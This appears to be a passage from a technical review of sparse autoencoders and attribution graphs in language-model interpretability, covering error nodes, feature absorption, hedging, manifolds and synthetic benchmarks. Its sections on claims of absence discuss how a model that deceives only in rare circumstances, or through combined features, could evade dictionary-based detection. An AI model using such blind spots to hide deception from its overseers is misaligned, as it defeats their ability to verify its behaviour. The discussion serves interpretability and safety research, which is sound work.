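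Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimated how far the model's preference between "is" and "are" would move if one node took its value from the other input. The circuit consists of the nodes with the largest effects. To test it, they set every other node to its average value and computed the *faithfulness*

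$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb, measured on the circuit $C$, the full model $M$ and the empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which every node has its average value.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted that performance, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. This makes sense because an omission in the residual stream can affect the output of every earlier layer, not just one.

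The error nodes could not perform the task alone. When Marks and colleagues removed a few important atoms and kept every error node, the model's performance disappeared. They call this second test *completeness*. A circuit is complete in this sense if little of the behaviour survives without it.

With error nodes, the decomposition sums exactly to the activations for any dictionary, however bad. If a dictionary had no atoms, the error nodes would contain the entire activations, apart from a constant, and a circuit made of them would be perfectly faithful. Faithfulness is therefore evidence about the atoms only if researchers remove the error nodes or report how much of the effect passes through them.

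Circuit studies still use the residual, the part of each activation that the reconstruction leaves out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keeps it at every layer in its experiments on Gemma 2 2B, although the autoencoders have about 100 active atoms per activation. Between 10,700 and 31,100 atoms per example receive a nonzero attribution score.

Another option is to use neurons, which leave no residual. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 of them to explain half of the performance, but their "neurons" included coordinates of layer outputs, which have no special meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that on agreement tasks in Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of activations inside the MLP are about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, at similar faithfulness and completeness. The smaller circuits come close to autoencoder circuits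 on both measures, and the results on Gemma 2 9B are similar. The choice of neurons may therefore explain part of the advantage of atoms in the earlier comparison. The neurons may still be polysemantic, so a circuit without a residual can be harder to read.

### What the error nodes do in Gemma 2 2B

Exploratory experiments on Gemma 2 2B give some idea of how replacing error nodes with their averages affects the network. The task was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Researchers kept about 16,000 prompts on which the model was confident. When they set the residual-stream error nodes at the last token to their average values in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13.

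Next they left the error nodes at their averages but restored the original values of important atoms in layers 18 and 19. Restoring about 25 atoms was enough to bring faithfulness back to roughly 0.8. Most of the damage therefore seems to pass through atoms that later dictionaries contain, including one that appears to represent a plural subject.

The earlier error nodes may hold intermediate results from which the network computes these atoms. Alternatively, removing the residual may make an activation so unusual that later layers malfunction. Replacing the error nodes' values with those from an input with the opposite answer moved the model towards that answer. This favours the first explanation, because it implies that the error nodes carry information about the particular prompt.

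No single layer seems to be responsible. Averaging the error nodes in a few neighbouring layers usually did little harm, but averaging those in layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Networks can compensate for damage to one component, so error nodes may still matter even if removing a few of them has little effect.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the paper's cross-layer version, each atom reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a *replacement model*.

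With 10 million atoms, the replacement model for an 18-layer research network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. Errors in the replacement model accumulate because each layer's input already contains errors from earlier layers.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as a constant and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its *attribution graph* shows how strongly tokens, atoms and error nodes, which represent the added constants, influence later atoms and the output. Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing a computation backwards stops at one. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*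 also includes error nodes in its graphs.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute strengths of each node's inputs, scaled to sum to 1.

- The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- The *replacement score* is the share of total influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. If someone walks backwards from the output, choosing each input with probability equal to its share, this is the chance of ending at a token instead of an error node.

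If every node in a chain receives 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.9 however long the chain is. The replacement score falls to 0.81 after two steps and 0.48 after seven, because an error node can interrupt the path at each step.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Transcoders, 10 million atoms | Completeness | Replacement |
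|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table.

People usually read a smaller graph than the one the transcoder produces. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and count their influence as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and the default graph, with 55 nodes, had a score of 0.70.

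Even a graph with perfect scores would leave out part of what the network did, because the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Neither score falls when a step that determines those patterns is missing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, its graph traced the answer "B" to an atom for tokens that follow "(B)". The graph did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step determined where attention went.

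The corrected model can also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Suppose an MLP output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, so the error node adds 2. If halving the layer's input halves both the true output and the prediction, the true output becomes 5, but the corrected model gives 4 + 2 = 6 because its error node stays at 2.

Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the original network and its dictionary-based replacement, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one atom on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first atom from the original network. The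 graphs are therefore useful for forming hypotheses, which then need testing on the original network.

### Small residuals with large effects

A reconstruction can explain nearly all the variance in an activation and still omit information the network needs. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation has a standard deviation of 10, and the second is 0.5 for plural subjects and −0.5 for singular ones, which are equally common. A later layer uses the sign of the second coordinate to choose between "are" and "is". A dictionary with one atom, along the first coordinate, explains 99.75% of the variance, but if its reconstruction replaces the activation, the network chooses the right verb no more often than chance.

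The average loss might not reveal the problem either. If one token in 1,000 depends on this choice and the probability the model gives that token falls from 1 to 1/2, the average loss rises by $\ln 2 / 1000$, or about 0.0007. With the losses of 2 and 12 from the earlier example, the loss recovered would still be above 99.99%.

Engels and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether real residuals are unusually harmful for their size. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same length did, and called the errors pathological. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, found that this gap disappeared when the comparison used the direction between two real activations instead of a random one. The difference between two real activations is the kind of change that carries information, so a residual that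 does as much damage may well carry information too.

The missing part can also be concentrated in the inputs an investigator most needs to understand. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, disguising the request with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Such text is rare in the transcoder's training data, and a good average score on ordinary text does not reveal the failure.

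## Features that the dictionary misses, merges or splits

Training minimises a loss averaged over many activations, so a rare feature has little influence on the dictionary, however important it is when it occurs. Suppose a feature has strength $a$, occurs in a fraction $p$ of activations and is perpendicular to all the others. Giving it an atom lowers the average squared error by $pa^2$. A dictionary with only $m$ atoms therefore minimises this error by representing the $m$ features with the largest $pa^2$ and leaving out the rest.

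Missing features may hardly affect the fraction of variance explained. In ordinary text, the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/r$. If 100 million equally strong features followed the same rule, a dictionary with atoms for only the 10 million most common would explain about 88% of the variance while missing 90% of the features. To include features half as common as the rarest of those 10 million, the dictionary would need twice as many atoms.

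Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem in 2024, when they trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found atoms for only about 60% of the boroughs in their 34-million-atom dictionary. They also reported a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have an atom for it.

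The test was possible because the boroughs form a known list and the model can answer questions about them correctly. Someone looking in the dictionary for a borough that has no atom would not find it. The reconstruction may still contain the information, since a few broader atoms might together identify the borough.

### Absorption

A dictionary can have an atom for a feature and still miss many of its occurrences. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace one such failure to features that form a hierarchy. Take a parent feature $f_1$, "starts with S", and a child feature $f_2$, "is the word *short*". The child never occurs without the parent. If both have strength 1 and perpendicular unit-length directions, these two dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly:

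| | True features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| First atom | $f_1$ | $f_1$ |
| Second atom | $f_2$ | $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ |
| Code for "sun" | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Code for "short" | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, \sqrt2)$ |
| Sum of coefficients for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure. Its first atom looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short", because the second atom already supplies that part of the activation. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

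Training can reach this solution gradually. Let the second atom point along $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and let the encoder subtract $\delta f_2$ when it computes the first coefficient. The reconstruction stays exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues let the second atom grow longer as $\delta$ increases, and prove that the expected sum of the two coefficients is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

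where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. The sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. If atoms must have length 1, the sum for "short" is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls all the way to $\delta = 1$. This is the "poodle plus $c$ times dog" ambiguity again. Exact reconstruction leaves the choice of $c$ open, and the L1 penalty settles it in favour of a wrong answer.

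Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is not strict. In one toy model, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's atom still fired at only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. Using one atom instead of two leaves room in the code for another.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real networks by prompting Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and training a *probe*, a linear classifier, to predict that letter from the activations. In one public dictionary of about 16,000 atoms, atom 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Atom 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the value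 for atom 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

Setting atom 1085 to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct letter far more than doing the same to any other atom. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the atom before setting it to zero. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" component of an atom that anyone browsing the dictionary would label "short".

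Their absorption rate generalises this case:

1. Find the atom, or small group of atoms, that best identifies words with a given first letter.
2. Collect the words on which none of these atoms fires but the probe is right.
3. For each word, estimate how much every atom contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count an absorption if one atom clearly dominates and its direction overlaps with the probe's.

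The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words starting with a given letter that the probe identifies. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in dictionaries with more atoms or sparser codes, and it varied widely between letters. It is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases in which several atoms share the absorbed direction or the parent's atom fires weakly. First letters also form an unusually clean hierarchy, so the rates may not apply to other features.

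Absorption also makes editing unreliable. Chanin and colleagues switched off the atom for a word's first letter and switched on the atom for a different letter. The model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

### Hedging and the wrong L0

Sparsity causes absorption, but minimizing reconstruction error can also distort atoms. Suppose "starts with S" ($f_1$) occurs alone in 20% of activations and together with "short" ($f_2$) in another 5%, and the dictionary has room for one atom. With no offset and the best possible codes, an atom along $f_1$ leaves an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting it about 13° towards $f_2$ lowers the error to 0.038, because the atom then fits both kinds of activation fairly well. The best atom therefore mixes the two features. If they never occurred together, it would be exactly $f_1$.

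Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this effect *feature hedging* in 2025. It occurs when a dictionary is too narrow and features are correlated. In this example, a second atom would make the compromise unnecessary but would also allow absorption, so changing the number of atoms can replace one error with the other.

Matryoshka autoencoders discourage absorption because their small inner dictionary cannot use the later atoms. If an atom for "starts with S" in the inner dictionary failed to fire on "short", that dictionary's reconstruction error would rise. But the inner dictionary is narrow by design, which makes it prone to mixing correlated features, since mixing lowers the error when a dictionary is narrow.

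An L0 limit that is too strict produces atoms that mix features, even when the dictionary has enough atoms for every feature. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone in 20% of activations and occur together in 10%. With two atoms and TopK at $k=2$, the true features give zero error. At $k=1$, they give an average squared error of 0.1, because the code has to drop one feature whenever both are present. Rotating one atom 22.5° towards the other reduces the error to about 0.059, so at $k=1$ a wrong dictionary scores better than the correct one. A limit that is too loose also permits wrong solutions, such as the four diagonal atoms that reconstruct a whole plane with two active at a time.

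*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general form of this trade-off, in which the dictionary with the lowest error at a fixed sparsity can have polysemantic atoms. Explained variance is then a poor guide for choosing between dictionaries.

No single L0 is correct for real dictionaries either. On the first-letter task, atoms in dictionaries with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At a higher L0, they missed fewer words but raised more false alarms. The best compromise was an L0 of roughly 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. It also depended on the letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. A setting that suits one feature may therefore distort another in the same dictionary.

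### Whether larger dictionaries refine smaller ones

A larger dictionary sometimes has several specific atoms where a smaller one has a single general atom. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. For example, one small dictionary had an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one had separate atoms for letters, digits and encoded ASCII within base64. Early results like this fitted the idea that small dictionaries contain coarse versions of the true features, which larger ones might refine until nothing is left to split. Splitting does little harm when the new atoms together cover everything the old one did, as when an atom for words starting with L divides into one for capitals and one for lower case.

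Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries converge in this way on *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic. *Complete* corresponds to coverage, and *atomic* means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. They then inserted atoms from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call *stitching*, which showed that the smaller ones had missed information.

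Some inserted atoms reduced the error, but others increased it because they duplicated something already in the smaller dictionary. The researchers had to remove the corresponding old atoms before inserting these. Atoms whose cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to be new. By this rule of thumb, 657 of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest.

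One of the 657 atoms responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's average squared error rises from 2.70 on inputs where this atom is inactive to 3.29 on inputs where it is active. For the dictionary that contains the atom, the error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

Despite these gaps, the smallest dictionary recovered 91.5% of the loss, and one with twice as many atoms recovered only 94.2%. Some of the 657 new atoms may be due to chance in training rather than the larger dictionary size, since even dictionaries of equal size share only some of their atoms between runs. The smaller dictionary was still incomplete, because adding such atoms improved it on average.

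To test whether the atoms of larger dictionaries are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the atoms. This *meta-SAE* expressed the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary as sparse combinations of 2,304 directions, with about four directions per atom. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E.

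Given descriptions of the meta-SAE directions used to reconstruct one atom, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching atom from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The directions also resembled the atoms of a small dictionary trained directly on the activations. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with those atoms and retrained its encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

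It is less clear how far this shows that "Einstein" has parts. An autoencoder produces sparse combinations from any vectors, and this one explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The remaining 45% could include a direction specific to Einstein. Absorption would produce an atom like this by combining that specific direction with the directions of broader features that are always present with it. In that case, the network would have a feature for Einstein, which the dictionary has mixed with others.

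The dictionaries did not converge as they grew. Larger ones contained new information, finer versions of atoms from smaller dictionaries, and combinations of those atoms that improved sparsity without adding information. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features. They studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

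### Features that are not single directions

Some features span more than one dimension, so a dictionary can only represent them with several atoms. For example, if a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, the feature takes up a plane. Four atoms, along the positive and negative axes of the plane, reconstruct the circle exactly with at most two active at once. Twenty atoms spaced evenly around the circle explain about 99% of the variance with only one active at a time. Their coefficients add up to at most 1, compared with up to 1.41 for the four atoms, so a strong enough sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary.

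Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study this problem for *manifolds*, smooth shapes such as circles and curved surfaces. They model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold, with only a few manifolds present at once. The usual linear model is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. An autoencoder can represent a manifold in three ways:

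- *Capture*: a small, fixed group of atoms spans the space around the manifold, and the encoder uses that group for every point.
- *Shattering*: each atom covers its own stretch of the manifold, and different stretches share almost no atoms.
- *Dilution*: many redundant atoms overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

A dictionary can provably capture a feature when it contains as many suitable atoms as the feature's space has dimensions, the atoms are nearly perpendicular and the reconstruction error is low. For a circle, the absolute inner product of any two atoms must be below one-third. This result assumes that an ideal search, rather than a trained encoder, finds the codes. Nonnegative codes require more atoms. Two atoms with nonnegative coefficients reach only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three.

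Bhalla and colleagues found that concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years form curved shapes (manifolds) in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to that of "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape. They trained five kinds of autoencoder and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These dictionaries did not capture the manifolds compactly, and reconstructing one took many more atoms than it has dimensions. For years, some atoms fired on years with the same last digit, and others followed the decade.

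This could also account for some of the disagreement between training runs. The 20 atoms could start at any angle around the circle and fit just as well, so two runs might find different atoms for the same feature. It would also explain why steering with one atom often works badly, since a straight push along one atom takes the activation off the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues try to recover the shapes afterwards by grouping atoms. Similar directions are a poor basis for this, since the atoms that span a plane may be perpendicular. They instead record which atoms are on ($s_a = 1$) or off ($s_a = -1$) for each activation and fit an *Ising model*, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

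$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\,s_a s_b + \sum_a h_a s_a\Big)$$

$h_a$ accounts for how often each atom fires alone. A positive $J_{ab}$ means two atoms fire together more than the rest of the model explains, as in capture, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. Strong values of either sign indicate a possible group. On Llama, the method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one related to measurement uncertainty in science. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because atoms that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

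A linear dictionary can therefore be complete for curved features in terms of reconstruction, and possibly behaviour, because atoms that span the right space can reproduce every point in it. It cannot have full coverage if coverage means one atom per feature. If a group of atoms can also count as representing a feature, the claim of completeness depends on having found the groups as well. For example, a list of 20 atoms for different hours does not show that the network treats 23:00 and 01:00 as neighbours.

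### Concepts that extend across an image

Dictionaries for image models also break concepts into pieces. A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and computes an activation for each. Mencattini and colleagues point out that the usual loss adds up a separate term for every patch, so shuffling the patches along with their codes leaves it unchanged. This is like assuming that neighbouring patches have statistically independent codes, but in real images grass or a ceiling usually covers many adjacent patches. The loss does not favour one atom that covers the whole ceiling over several that each cover scattered parts of it.

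*Spatial-SAE* divides each patch's code into a smooth part, which should resemble the codes of neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. A test on DINOv2 with labelled photographs compared the best single atom for each class with a trained linear classifier. For TopK autoencoders, the atoms' score relative to the classifier rose from 57.5 to 65.4. Reconstruction got worse, with explained variance down by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly.

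Mencattini and colleagues consider this a worthwhile trade-off because most concepts extend over regions. But the labels are also regions, so the test favours smooth atoms and would reveal little about small details that the new dictionary loses. The encoder also computes the smooth part of a patch's code from neighbouring patches alone, so an active atom in that part may describe the surroundings more than the patch's own activation. The result still shows that a dictionary with better reconstruction can match recognisable concepts less well.

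### Claims of absence

The absence of an atom for deceiving the user shows that the network has no such feature only if the dictionary captures every feature in the network, and every failure described above makes that doubtful. The feature might be too rare for the dictionary to learn an atom for it, absorbed into more specific atoms, mixed with a correlated feature, or spread over several atoms, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

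An investigator who does find a candidate atom can instead check that it never fires. If it fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that it is inactive on all of $N$ independent samples is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If an atom never fires in a million samples, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about three in a million. At that rate, it would still fire about 300 times over 100 million requests.

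The bound applies to the atom. To extend it to the feature, we need to know the share $r$ of the feature's occurrences in which the atom fires. The bound then becomes $3/(rN)$, so it doubles if the atom fires in half of those cases. If the dictionary has no atom for the feature, $r$ is zero and no number of samples gives a bound.

The value of $r$ must also hold for the cases that matter. Absorption leaves systematic gaps, so an atom for deception could work on every test example and fail on one particular kind of deception. The samples must come from the situations of interest, because a model that deceives only in rare circumstances might never do so in a million ordinary prompts. The samples must also be independent, and tokens from the same document are not.

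Showing that a feature is present requires much less than showing that it is absent. One well-tested atom is enough to show that a network represents deception, no matter how many other features the dictionary lacks. Its strongest examples are not an adequate test. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming atoms after such examples gives a false sense of security, since Claude 3 Sonnet's "Golden Gate Bridge" atom fires mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature by strength. Evidence that the activations contain the information supports a weak claim. The stronger claim that the network uses the information requires changing the feature and measuring the effect.

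### Whether completeness is needed

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues argued for listing all of a model's features. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and thought that being able to go through every feature would be a promising way to do this. The argument is strongest for dangers that nobody has thought of, because a complete list would include them, while a probe can find only properties that someone has named and collected examples of.

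There may be no single complete list of features. If "Einstein" can be one feature or a combination of six, and a circle can be one feature or 20 atoms, the number of entries depends on the description chosen. Even a complete list might not show whether a network is deceptive. A network could deceive by combining a representation of what is true with one of what the user believes, and neither would look alarming alone, so someone would also have to examine how features interact. Elhage and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, since they described listing the features as a step towards showing that certain circuits do not exist.

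Other researchers reply that much of interpretability doesn't require completeness. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task, such as steering a model or removing knowledge from it. Success on these tasks can be measured directly, so a dictionary that misses half the features may still be good enough. An incomplete dictionary can also suggest hypotheses to test with other methods. When the property is known in advance, it may be better to use a probe instead of a dictionary. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, no autoencoder's atom matched the probe at recognising first letters.

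This reply is convincing for those uses, but good results on steering or classification provide no evidence that a model lacks some unnamed feature, which is the assurance that made completeness attractive. A researcher who wants assurance without a full list of features needs a narrower claim, such as that whatever the dictionary omits cannot change a particular output by more than a stated amount. Establishing this would not require identifying the missing features.

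## Tests on data with known features

No complete list of a language model's features exists, so researchers also test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from known features. They fix a dictionary, sample sparse codes, and multiply the two to produce activation vectors. They then train an SAE on the vectors alone and compare its atoms and codes with the originals. This lets them measure directly how much of the original dictionary the SAE recovers.

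### Scores for recovery

The simplest score is the *mean maximum cosine similarity*. For each true feature $f_i$, it takes the cosine with the closest atom, and it averages these cosines over all $n$ features:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a \cos(f_i, d_a)$$

Some researchers average over atoms instead of features, which measures how well the dictionary's atoms match real features, even if the dictionary misses others. For example, if there are three perpendicular features and a dictionary has two atoms that exactly match the first two, the average over features is 0.67, but the average over atoms is 1.

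The mean matched cosine pairs atoms with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity over the pairs. Papers on synthetic data usually call it the MCC, and researchers also use it to compare training runs. If the dictionary has fewer atoms than there are features, the average leaves out the unmatched features. A dictionary can therefore score 1 while missing most of the features, as the two-atom dictionary again does.

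Low scores should be compared with chance, because among 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it.

A second group of scores measures whether atoms fire at the right times. Each atom is treated as a detector of its closest true feature. *Precision* is the share of the atom's firings in which the feature is present, and *recall* is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the atom fires. The *F1 score* combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. An atom with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.62. Accuracy would be misleading, because an atom that never fires is 99.9% accurate for a feature that occurs once in 1,000 activations. Recall is also the share $r$ needed to bound how often a feature occurs from the fact that its atom did not fire.

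### Good reconstruction with few features recovered

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Earlier synthetic tests had typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions. In the new test, the features fired independently, about 20 at a time, with varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and roughly how many fired at once.

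In the first version, all features were equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the dictionary. The problem was still hard, because sparse optimisation needs $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, which is about 102 here, ignoring constants, and the data have 100. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on the number of active features in each activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they do not test this. TopK's success is surprising because the true number of active features varies, mostly between 11 and 29, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can follow that variation.

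In the second version, frequencies ranged from about 6% down to three in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages look less bad when features are weighted by how often they fire. Under this frequency distribution, the most frequent 43% of features produce nearly 99% of all firings, and the most frequent 7–9% produce 50–59%. TopK therefore missed most of the features but little of the activity, while the other three missed much of both. Explained variance did not reflect this difference.

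Recovery is possible even with a high ratio of features to dimensions. Chen and colleagues used the same ratio, with 4,096 random features in 128 dimensions, and their bias-adjusting algorithm recovered nearly all of them from 100,000 samples. But each sample contained only three features, all with equal weight. Cui and colleagues concluded that full recovery requires extremely sparse features, and their synthetic tests support this. The number of active features per sample may therefore matter more than the ratio, although these experiments also differ in their training methods.

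### SynthSAEBench

Independent features leave out the correlations and hierarchies that cause hedging and absorption. Some earlier generators included a little of this structure. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for instance, divided the features into groups and drew each sample from a single group. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard benchmark that combines several kinds of structure at a larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and generates an activation as follows:

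1. Draw one normally distributed number per feature, with correlations between them. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its frequency. For a frequency of 5%, the threshold is 1.645.
2. Give each firing feature a strength.
3. Switch off every child feature whose parent is off, and leave at most one child active under each parent. Scale the strength of each remaining child by that of its parent.
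4. Multiply the strengths by the feature directions, which are random and nearly perpendicular, and add a fixed offset.

The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. It covers 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 have no parent or children. On average, about 34 features are active at once. A feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy, because the added correlations are weak. With the benchmark's settings, the typical correlation between two of the underlying normal variables is about 0.05.

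The recommended SAE has 4,096 atoms, deliberately fewer than the number of features in the data, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect every language model to have more features than its dictionary has atoms. They trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, whereas supervised linear classifiers trained on the same activations reached 0.97. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on every measure. For all designs, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports MCC values mostly between 0.56 and 0.79 for a later set of 35 SAEs on the same benchmark.

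Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark and got a different ranking:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Mean maximum cosine, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Mean maximum cosine, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

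Matryoshka's last place contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results. TopK's first place does not, because they did not test that design. Training may explain part of the disagreement, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found many dead atoms in Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 and added a loss term to revive them. The two teams also used different scores. In this table, unlike in the earlier experiment, explained variance and feature recovery rank the designs in almost the same order.

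Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, not the linear representation hypothesis, because the hypothesis holds in their data by construction. This goes a little too far, because the 10,752 child features are strictly nested. The "dog" and "poodle" ambiguity therefore applies to all of them, and no method could resolve it from reconstruction and L0 alone. The ambiguity affects the directions of atoms but not when they fire, so it can lower the MCC without lowering F1.

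### Better encoders and worse atoms

An SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit had the best explained variance on the benchmark but poor MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance even though its MCC and F1 fell, while the other designs explained less variance.

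Their explanation is that the search selects atoms that overlap with the residual by chance. After the search has accounted for the features that have atoms, the residual still contains features that don't, and with thousands of atoms, one will point in roughly the same direction. If the residual has a random direction, the best of 4,096 random atoms removes about 5% of the residual's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Each such step lowers the error but adds a false firing to the code.

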